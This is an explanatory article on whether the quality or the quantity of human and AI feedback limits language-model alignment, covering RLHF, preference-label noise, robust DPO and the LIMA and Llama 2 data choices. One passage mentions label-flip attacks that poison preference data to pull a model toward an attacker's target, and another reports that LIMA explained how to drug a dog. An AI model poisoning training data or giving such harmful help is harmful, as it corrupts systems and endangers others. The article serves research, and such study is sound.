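# Does the Quality or the Quantity of Feedback Data Limit Progress in Aligning Language Models?

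## What is feedback data, and what would it mean for it to be the limit?

Feedback data consists of the examples and judgments that developers use to teach a language model how to answer. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. It can then continue text fluently, but what it writes may be false, insulting or irrelevant. Developers therefore train the model further on answers that people or other models have written, compared or graded. This is the usual way of aligning a model, which means getting it to act as its users and developers intend.

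Too little feedback could limit progress in aligning language models, and so could feedback that measures the wrong thing or measures it badly. A developer can spend the same money on hiring more annotators, or on having the current ones take longer over each answer and someone else check the results. Choosing between these is difficult because "quality" and "quantity" each cover several different things.

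### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure that most later work follows, which they used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) illustrate the steps with a single prompt, "Do you know who the South African president is?" The prompt comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models.

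First, an annotator writes a good answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa. The prompt and answer together are called a demonstration, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce such answers. OpenAI's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

Good answers take time to write, and qualities such as tone have no single correct wording to imitate. People often find it easier to compare answers, so the annotator next sees two written by models. In the PRISM case, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018, and another named Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. The two answers and the participant's choice make a preference pair.

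Developers then fit a reward model to many such pairs. It is a language model whose final layer puts out a single number, r, in place of a next word. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these scores to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so an annotator should pick the Ramaphosa answer 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 raises that to 95 times, and a difference of zero makes the two choices equally likely. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because comparisons give information only about the difference between two scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the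 recorded choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator picked the Ramaphosa answer and 1.31 if they mistakenly picked the Zuma answer. A mistaken label on a clear case therefore changes the scores more than a correct one does.

Some disagreement among annotators follows from the formula. Two people who each pick the better answer with probability 0.73 will agree on 61% of those pairs, even if neither is careless. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

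The last step trains the policy, the model that users will eventually talk to. The policy answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels at this stage), and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, then makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model because the reward model is only an estimate. As Liu and colleagues explain, optimization can concentrate on the answers that the reward model overrates, so a small average error on the collected pairs does little to guarantee a good policy. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It worked well enough that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

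Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the comparisons but has a judge model, which is a language model instructed to compare answers, decide them. A rubric replaces the comparison with a grade against written criteria. A verifiable reward comes from a deterministic check by a program, such as a unit test. *Autorubric* (2026) notes that rubric grades lack this determinism.

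### Kinds of quality and kinds of quantity

The simplest fault in a label is random error. An annotator misreads a question or clicks the wrong option, and the next annotator is just as likely to make the opposite mistake. These errors cancel out with enough extra labels.

Systematic errors push training in the same direction every time, so collecting more of the same feedback reinforces them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found an example in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks in which hidden tests decide the reward. One task asks for a deprecation warning without specifying the wording, but the hidden test accepts only the exact text in the project's own fix. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the project's sentence, and four others failed on the wording alone. Training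 on more attempts at that task would mostly teach the model that sentence. In controlled experiments on a fairly simple task, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that some patterns of systematic error only slowed learning while others stalled or wrecked it, and that the overall error rate was a poor guide to which would happen.

Whether a label counts as an error depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the designers may overrule any label they think is wrong. If annotators supply evidence about a fact, expertise matters and agreement is a good sign. If they have authority as a representative sample of the public, disagreement is part of the result, and there may be nothing to correct. Even when annotators agree closely, their labels may lack validity, meaning that they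 don't measure what they should.

The quality of feedback data also depends on the answers themselves. SFT teaches a model the weaknesses of a demonstration along with its strengths, and a comparison between two bad answers shows only which is less bad. Answers also affect label accuracy, since people rank two answers more reliably when they differ greatly in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyzes a simple model in which accuracy depends on the product of the annotator's ability and the spread in answer quality. Expected label accuracy is about 73% when the product is 2, 78% when it is 4 and 84% when it is 10. A developer could get the same increase from better annotators or from answers that vary more in quality, so a high error rate is not by itself evidence of poor annotators.

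The range of prompts matters. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each, and got slightly worse results than from their own 13,000 prompts. They attributed this partly to the public collections favouring tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

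Quantity can also mean several things. A developer can collect more prompts, more answers to each prompt, or more labels on each pair. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt teach a reward model much of the same information. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to treat all the pairs from a prompt as one training item. The number of pairs can therefore overstate how much information a dataset contains. Even so, *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found that, for the same number of annotations, ranking more answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts.

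Repeated labels on the same pair protect only against random error. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a judge model vote 32 times on each pair and kept the majority verdict. On questions of helpfulness, 92% of the votes matched the majority. Majority voting reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency but doesn't correct its biases.

### The limit as a marginal question

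To call quantity the limit is to make a claim about the next dollar: with all else fixed, it would improve the model more as extra labels than as better ones. Write V for the model's performance, n for the number of labels and q for their accuracy, with c_n the price of one more label and c_q the price of one more point of accuracy. Quantity is the tighter limit when

(∂V/∂n) / c_n > (∂V/∂q) / c_q

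and quality is the tighter limit when the inequality runs the other way. The same test works with any other kind of quality in place of accuracy. If both sides are close to zero, feedback is not the limit at all, and the money belongs elsewhere, perhaps in a stronger base model. The price c_q also tends to rise with n, since a larger dataset has more labels to recheck.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a test close to this form. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small seed set barely improved the project's reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

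The balance can tip the other way at another point. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 original labels to train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, then used the classifier to label more pairs cheaply. The classifier's labels were better training data until the competing set of original labels grew to somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500. The best approach also depends on the price of labels. When human labels are scarce, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends spending more effort on each comparison by having the annotator pick the best of many answers. When a judge model makes labels cheap, it recommends collecting more comparisons.

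The answer also depends on the training stage. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided fixed budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. Above that, the best share of preference pairs grew with the budget, but on mathematics they did little for a model that had seen no demonstrations. Using less than a tenth of the budget for demonstrations before training on preference pairs raised results on such tasks by 15 to 20%. The exact split seems to matter less. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that with budgets of 5,000 examples or more, 55 to 75% of the possible range of splits gave results within 10% of the best on most tasks. They also estimated that human annotation costs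 $0.50 to $1.00 per example and computing $0.0003 or less, for models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is a fair reason to count the budget in labels.

The effect of more preference data can depend on both the task and the model's capability. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs derived from forum votes. More pairs helped models of every size spot deliberately flawed answers. On questions with definite answers, mainly the larger models benefited, and on subjective preferences there was no clear trend. A small amount of data can even make a capable model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, which could already summarize, on 230 human preference pairs, and its win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20%. It needed about 6,000 pairs to recover its original win rate. Two other models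 started with win rates near zero, so theirs could hardly fall.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Many claims about quality rest on comparisons between two whole datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that 10,000 pairs from one public dataset, SafeRLHF, produced better reward models than 140,000 pairs from another, HH-RLHF. This doesn't establish that quality matters more than quantity, because the result could also come from differences in the prompts, answers or annotators, or from the safety portion of the benchmark, where SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, did especially well. The paper also tested the effect of random error alone by reversing a known share of the labels within a single dataset. Accuracy held up until that share reached 30 to 40%.

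Spending the same amount on each kind of data does not remove the problem. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human preference pair cost $1.30 and a synthetic one cost one or two cents, so $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or, for helpfulness, roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where they trained on both. But its gains flattened out before $1,000, and on helpfulness, $13,000 of human data overtook the synthetic peak for two of the three base models. These results can help a buyer choose a supplier, but they don't show which property of the data made the difference, because prompts, answers and labels all changed together. The researchers suspect that the quality of the synthetic data limited its gains, since a single small model wrote all of it and a single judge labeled it. Testing that would require a second generator or a second judge.

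Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, came much closer to changing only one thing. They used MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient notes from which a model must calculate medical risk scores. GPT-4 had helped produce the original reference answers, and at least 27% of those in the test set were probably wrong or impossible to compute. The team recalculated the answers with a newer model, then ran reinforcement learning twice, changing only the source of the reward labels. On cases that physicians had labeled, the model trained with the corrected labels scored 13.5 percentage points higher.

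Zhang and colleagues compared two training sets of 512 programming tasks each, one drawn from the original collection and one from tasks that had survived an audit of their tests. They matched the sets for difficulty, measured by how often the base model already succeeded. Over three runs each, the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two outside benchmarks. The audit mostly replaced flawed tasks and repaired few, so the gain may come partly from which tasks were in the set. The comparison needed outside benchmarks because training reward is computed from the same labels that are being tested. Another training set, which left out every task the base model never solved, earned the highest training reward but showed no overall advantage on the benchmarks.

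An equal-size design measures only one side of the inequality, the gain from better labels. Measuring the other side, the gain from more data, requires another arm with the original tasks plus as many unaudited ones as the audit's budget would have bought. That budget could be far smaller than the full audit required. Zhang and colleagues confirmed each suspected error by running code, but a single model's rating without that step matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT. They have not tested whether tasks chosen by a single rating would train a model as well as those chosen by the full audit.

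## How many noisy labels is one accurate label worth?

Comparing better labels with more labels requires knowing how many noisy labels are worth one accurate label. If errors are random, a short calculation gives this number, which depends only on the flip rate, e, the probability that a preference label is the reverse of the correct one.

Suppose a reward model has to learn whether answers that cite a source are better than answers that don't. In each of many pairs, exactly one answer cites a source, and the correct label favours that answer in 55% of the pairs. Count a label as +1 if it favours the citing answer and −1 if it favours the other. Correct labels then average 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. This average is the signal, since an average of zero would mean that citing a source makes no difference. Random flips reverse a share e of the labels and leave the rest alone, so the average becomes

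(1 − e) × 0.10 − e × 0.10 = (1 − 2e) × 0.10

At a flip rate of 0.3 the average is 0.04, which means that the labels favour the citing answer in only 52% of pairs.

Flips shrink the average, but individual labels still scatter between +1 and −1 about as widely as before. The standard error of the average, its typical random error, is therefore about 1/√n for n labels, with or without flips. To show that an average of 0.10 is two standard errors above zero, the developer needs a standard error of 0.05, which takes 400 labels. If flips shrink the average to 0.04, the standard error must be 0.02, which takes 2,500 labels, or 6.25 (1/0.4²) times as many. In general, flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2e)².

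| Flip rate | Share of the signal left | Noisy labels worth one correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 |

One label from an annotator who errs 10% of the time is worth four from an annotator who errs 30% of the time, because 6.25 / 1.56 is 4. If prompts and answers cost nothing, a developer should be willing to pay the more accurate annotator up to four times as much per label.

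The formula also gives values for the marginal test: at 70% accuracy, one more percentage point of accuracy is worth about as much as 10% more labels, while at 90% it is worth only 5% more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* put the cost of labeling a preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, a developer with 10,000 labels that are 70% accurate should pay no more than $100 to $700 for another point of accuracy, because the same money would buy 1,000 more labels.

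The calculation assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong, err independently, and are equally likely to err on every pair. The last assumption is unrealistic because annotators err more often when two answers are close in quality. The calculation also assumes that correct labels would split almost evenly between the two answers. When correct labels mostly agree, they vary little, so flips reduce precision proportionally more. If correct labels favoured the citing answer in 95% of pairs, measuring that share to a given precision would take about 29 times as many labels at a flip rate of 0.3 as it would without flips.

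Published estimates put many datasets in the half of the table where it takes more noisy labels to match one accurate label. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects figures on how often labels differ from a reference, such as an expert's choice. Crowd workers differed from it on 19 to 37% of comparisons on one benchmark, and reward models on 21 to 37% across four datasets. If all of the crowd workers' disagreement were random error, one correct label would be worth 2.6 to 15 of theirs. Some of the disagreement is difference of opinion, so the true figure is probably lower.

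### Three labels on one pair, or one label on each of three

A developer can lower the flip rate by asking three annotators about each pair and keeping the majority's choice. At a flip rate of 0.3, all three are wrong with probability 0.027 and exactly two are wrong with probability 0.189, so the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. That reduces the exchange rate from 6.25 to 3.1. But each majority choice requires three labels, so matching one correct label takes 9.3 labels, compared with 6.25 when each pair is labeled once. Part of the loss occurs because the vote treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous choice.

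This comparison treats the pairs themselves as free. If producing a pair costs c times as much as labeling it once, the single-label strategy costs 6.25 × (c + 1) and the majority strategy costs 3.1 × (c + 3). These are equal when c is about 1, so single labels are cheaper when a pair costs less to produce than to label once. If annotators are more accurate, the threshold is higher. At a flip rate of 0.1, it is about 4. A language model can write two short answers very cheaply, so single labels should usually be the better choice for ordinary preference data. Repeated labels make more sense for a programming task that took an engineer a day to build.

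Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, ran this comparison on four language tasks: detecting offensive posts, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying the sentiment of reviews, and answering questions about news articles. They used 12,000 labels either to label 12,000 examples once or to label 4,000 examples three times. Single labels gave better results on every task and with every model, from a simple word-based classifier to a transformer with 750 million parameters. The average lead was between 1.1 and 1.8 points. On some tasks that is no larger than the variation between training runs, but all eleven comparisons favored single labels.

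Better labels alone would not have helped much in that experiment. Training on the best available label for each of the 12,000 examples improved results by only 0.5 to 1.5 points over training on single labels.

A compromise beat both plain strategies on all four tasks when results were averaged over the models. Chen and colleagues labeled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples that the model fitted worst. Choosing the 1,000 examples at random gave worse results, so the benefit came from finding likely errors. On the sentiment task, 57% of the examples the method picked had wrong labels.

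*Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) also favoured single labels, in this case for image recognition. Its method trains a model on the raw labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model, and then retrains with more weight on the reliable workers. If all workers are equally accurate, single labels are the best choice in theory once accuracy reaches 82.5%. That threshold comes from an upper bound on the error, and in the paper's experiments single labels still performed better at much lower accuracy. One experiment used the raw annotations behind MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that each show several objects. With a total of 35,000 annotations, labeling each image once worked better than labeling fewer images up to seven times.

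Both studies therefore agree with the arithmetic when examples are plentiful. The exception is a workforce of very uneven quality. Khetan and colleagues simulated one in which only about a fifth of the workers were reliable and the rest guessed among ten classes. A standard method did better with five labels per image than with one, because it could identify the guessers only by how well workers agreed with one another. The calculation above omits this benefit because it treats all annotators as equally good.

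### What random flips do to preference training

Plain DPO takes every label at face value. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replaced its penalty on each pair with a corrected one:

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the label as given − e × penalty for the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

A pair with the same ordinary penalties as the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers has a penalty of 0.31 for the correct label and 1.31 for the wrong one. At a flip rate of 0.3, the corrected penalties are −0.44 and 2.06. The correct label appears 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, so the corrected penalty averages 0.31, the same as with clean data, and the flips no longer bias training. But the gap between the two penalties has grown from 1 to 2.5, so each label adds more random variation. Averaging away 2.5 times the variation takes 2.5² = 6.25 times the labels, the same exchange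 rate as before.

Chowdhury and colleagues proved a guarantee of the same form. The error of the corrected method is at most on the order of (1/(1 − 2e)) × √(d/n), where e is the flip rate, d is the number of trained parameters and n is the number of pairs. To reach the same error, the method therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as plain DPO needs on clean data. The proof assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, that training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features, and that the starting model's answers cover the relevant range of features. In practice, the developer has to estimate the flip rate by trying several values.

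They also tested the method on an easy task, training GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Plain DPO's average reward was 0.99 on clean data and 0.88 with 40% of the labels reversed, while the corrected version reached 0.99 despite the reversed labels. At that flip rate, the 10,000 labels were worth about 400 correct ones, which was apparently enough for this task.

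Even without a correction, random flips leave the order of the answers intact. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, worked out what plain DPO learns from flipped labels if it has unlimited data. Where the true probability of preferring one answer is P, DPO settles on

P + (1 − 2P) × e

At a flip rate of 0.3, a true preference of 73% becomes 59%. In general, a flip rate of e multiplies the preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e, so the majority still prefers the same answer as long as e is below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that is optimal for any reward that ranks answers correctly beats the model it started from. Uncorrected flips mainly keep the policy closer to its starting point than it should be.

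In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how much label noise harms DPO, using models that are now small and old. They trained T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. They used the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model to set the correct label for each pair, then flipped a chosen share of the labels before training. The win rate was how often the trained model's answers outscored those of the model before DPO. Below a flip rate of 0.3, raising the flip rate by 0.1 lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 0.4, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 0.45, with a win rate above 50%, but at 0.5, where the labels hold no information, it made the model worse.

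The exchange rate explains this shape. The summarization data had 93,000 training entries, and the team drew four pairs for each prompt, which suggests roughly 370,000 pairs. These pairs would be worth about 60,000 correct ones at a flip rate of 0.3, 15,000 at 0.4 and 3,700 at 0.45. As the flip rate rises, a developer with far more labels than the task requires loses little at first, then quickly runs short.

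More recent results at moderate noise look similar. When *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reversed 20% of labels at random, plain DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, fell by 8.7%. The win rate of the paper's own method, which assigns a risk score to each word fragment, fell by only 2.9%.

How much noise a model can tolerate also depends on how easily it can tell the answers apart. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) found that for hard-to-separate data the number of labels must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), up to logarithmic terms, where e is the labels' error rate and γ measures how tightly examples of the same kind cluster in the model's internal representation. Halving γ therefore quadruples this bound, as does replacing an annotator who errs 10% of the time with one who errs 30% of the time.

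They checked the pattern by training Llama-3.1-8B to recognize statements that express particular attitudes. The model's representations separated the two sides of one attitude 3.6 times as widely as those of another, and accuracy on the first fell only at a higher flip rate. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements further and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less and tolerated less. A better starting model can thus reach higher accuracy with equally noisy labels.

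### Errors that point the same way

These results depend on flips being unrelated to the answers' content. Some biases are easy to make random. If annotators tend to pick whichever answer appears first, the developer can shuffle the order so that their mistakes favour neither kind of answer. Nishimori and colleagues give a harder example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They show that noise that affects one side of a comparison more than the other is mathematically equivalent to symmetric noise at the same average rate. But a reward model that can detect GPT-4's style will still learn to score that style higher, whatever order the answers appear in.

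In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used features of the answers, such as length, to choose which labels to reverse in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. With 40% of labels reversed, plain DPO on a model with 1 billion parameters ranked only 52% of clean test pairs correctly, down from 68%. The correction from Chowdhury and colleagues, which assumes the same flip rate for all pairs, reached 48%. A method that estimated a separate flip probability for each pair from the answers' lengths reached 71%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used features of that kind to generate the flips.

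The effect on the models' own writing was less consistent. Plain DPO's win rate against its starting model fell from 67% to 56% when 20% of labels were flipped, but was 64% when 40% were flipped. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels flipped, modeling the pattern of flips raised the win rate from 56% to 69%. Other methods look for unreliable pairs without assuming a particular cause. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, presents a method that learns how much weight to give each pair during training.

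More data can't remove a pattern of this kind, because only the random part of the total error shrinks as labels accumulate:

(typical error)² = (standard error)² + bias²

Suppose the shorter of two answers is better in 55% of pairs, and a developer wants to estimate that share from labels. One team of annotators makes no random mistakes but shares a preference for longer answers. In 8% of all pairs, they choose the longer answer when the shorter one is better. They are 92% accurate, but their labels favour the shorter answer in only 47% of pairs, a bias of 8 percentage points. A second team doesn't have this preference but reverses 30% of its labels at random, and the developer knows this rate and corrects for it. With n labels, the standard error of the estimate is about 50/√n percentage points for the first team and 125/√n for the second.

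| Number of labels | Typical error, 92% accurate team with a shared bias | Typical error, 70% accurate team with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4 points | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 8.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 100,000 | 8.0 points | 0.4 points |

The less accurate team overtakes the more accurate one after about 200 labels. From then on, the exchange rate is wrong, because it still treats each of the more accurate team's labels as worth more than four of the other team's. A developer who relies on the more accurate team also gets an estimate on the wrong side of 50%, and every additional label makes the false conclusion that longer answers are better look more certain.

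Small biases matter more as datasets grow. With 100 labels and no random flips, the standard error in this example is 5 points, and a bias of 1 point would hardly show. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, so the same bias accounts for most of the error. A developer who buys enough labels to average out random mistakes will therefore tend to be limited next by shared mistakes. Shared mistakes could explain why 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, although that test did not isolate the cause.

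Majority votes can make a shared mistake more common. If 60% of annotators make the same mistake on a certain kind of pair, a majority of three will be wrong about 65% of the time. The MS-COCO annotations may contain such shared errors. When Khetan and colleagues used all the raw annotations, about nine per image, their best method scored 0.451 on a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, compared with 0.512 for the dataset's final, checked labels. Nine independent opinions should remove most random error, so the workers probably shared some of their mistakes.

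Deliberately flipped labels can do more damage for the same reason. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies attackers who choose which labels to reverse so that the changes add up and pull the policy toward the attacker's target.

To detect a shared bias, developers need labels from a source that doesn't share it. In the example above, a few hundred careful labels on the same pairs would reveal the first team's preference for longer responses, because in almost all the disagreements the first team would have chosen the longer response. Developers can similarly use a small set of human labels to correct a much larger set of biased AI labels.

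## Can a thousand good examples replace a large dataset?

The best-known argument for small, careful datasets concerns demonstrations. Each demonstration contains a whole answer, often hundreds of words long, so it carries much more information than a preference label. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 demonstrations, without preference pairs or reinforcement learning. People often liked its answers at least as much as those of commercial chatbots.

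### The LIMA experiment

The researchers started from a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters and looked for varied prompts with answers in one consistent style. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, half on technical subjects and half on others such as cooking and travel. They chose the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer to each if users had given it a score of at least 10. They then filtered out answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. Another 200 examples came from wikiHow, using each article's title as the prompt and its text as the answer. The team picked 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit by hand because its users often vote for jokes. They took 50 more examples from an existing collection of language tasks and wrote the last 200 themselves, including polite refusals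 of 13 harmful requests.

The design followed from the paper's Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution of formats is roughly one of the many writing styles in the pretraining data. If alignment mostly selects a style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

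Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Because these figures include ties, a model compared with itself would score above 50%.

Only one comparison used the same base model as LIMA, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The team also trained that model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and workers tended to prefer LIMA. But the two datasets differed in the source and style of their answers as well as in size. The test prompts may also have favoured LIMA a little. One group on the team wrote 230 of them and another wrote the training prompts, but the paper acknowledges significant contact between the two groups.

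To separate the effects of quality, diversity and quantity, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different sets of examples, and ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of their answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, filtering for quality and style raised the average grade by 0.5 points. The filtered Stack Exchange examples also led to higher grades than 2,000 examples from wikiHow. The researchers attributed this to the greater diversity of the Stack Exchange examples, since every wikiHow prompt is a how-to question, but conceded that the two sites differ in other ways. Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades.

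That last result is narrow, because all the extra examples came from the same source and a chatbot's grades for helpfulness might not reflect improvement at, say, arithmetic. Still, the experiment suggests that more demonstrations of a style help little once the model has learned it.

Adding a new kind of example was much more useful. LIMA's training set contained no multi-turn conversations, and the model lost track in six of ten test conversations. After the team added 30 example dialogues, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

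LIMA was weaker on safety. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though with so few prompts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. It responded safely to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and in one case explained how to drug a neighbour's dog. Zhou and colleagues cautioned that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product, since an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could produce a weak answer. They also said that writing such examples takes great mental effort and is hard to scale up.

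### Other tests, other winners

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) trained two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on the LIMA examples. They compared these with models trained on the larger Instruct datasets, which had 56,200 and 59,300 examples and included many shorter tasks, such as reading comprehension and factual questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, the larger model trained on LIMA beat the one trained on the full Instruct set 60.7% of the time, but the Instruct model scored higher on a suite of 34 standard benchmarks.

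The LIMA models tended to write longer answers with more bullet points, and other researchers have found that GPT-4 favours both. The benchmarks mostly reward short, exact answers. The models therefore did better on whichever test rewarded answers more like their training examples.

The value of additional Instruct examples also depended on the test. On the benchmarks, MPT-30B did as well when trained on 1,000 random Instruct examples as on all 56,200. With GPT-4 as the judge, however, the model trained on 1,000 Instruct examples beat the LIMA model 20.5% of the time, while the model trained on all of them beat it 39.3% of the time.

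Mixing the two kinds of data was a good compromise. Jha and colleagues combined the LIMA examples with 5,000 Instruct examples for the smaller model and 1,000 for the larger one. On the benchmarks, the models trained on these mixtures scored close to those trained on the full Instruct sets. GPT-4 preferred the smaller mixed model to its LIMA-only counterpart 65.1% of the time, but the larger one only 46.7% of the time. The team trained one model on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

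A much larger experiment casts doubt on the value of LIMA's careful selection. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models of roughly 7 billion parameters on ten datasets. At 1,000 examples each, LIMA brought no substantial gain over random samples from Alpaca or UltraChat, two general-purpose datasets. On the three base models for which they varied dataset size, 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over 1,000.

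The type of data mattered more. Mathematics datasets improved mathematics scores, code datasets improved programming, and FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, made most results worse. The best general predictor of improvement was low perplexity, which means the base model already assigned the training text a high probability. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the model already has. It also suggests that a thousand ordinary examples in a familiar style may work about as well as a thousand carefully chosen ones, at least on these mostly standard benchmarks.

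### Few demonstrations and many comparisons

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, at 27,540 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). The team had set aside millions of examples from outside datasets because a smaller number from its own vendors gave better results. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those the annotators had written. It therefore moved its annotation effort to comparisons and collected more than 1.4 million.

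By the marginal test, one more demonstration brought Llama 2 almost no gain but cost as much as before. A model that already writes as well as its annotators has little to learn from copying them, but the annotators may still be able to tell which of its answers is better. Llama 2 is therefore evidence that a developer can have little use for more demonstrations and still want many more comparisons between answers.

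### Skills that keep improving

The main published challenge to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis came from researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

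P = a × D^(1/b)

The constants a and b depend on the task and the model. Doubling the data multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/b), so a large b means slow improvement. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The curve gives an accuracy of about 35% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, the full training set. Each doubling raises accuracy by about 9.5% of its current value, compared with about 3% on coding, where b was 23.43. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but on mathematics the gains continued well past 1,000 examples.

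After 100 mathematics examples, the model had largely stopped making formatting mistakes, as the hypothesis predicts, but its reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew.

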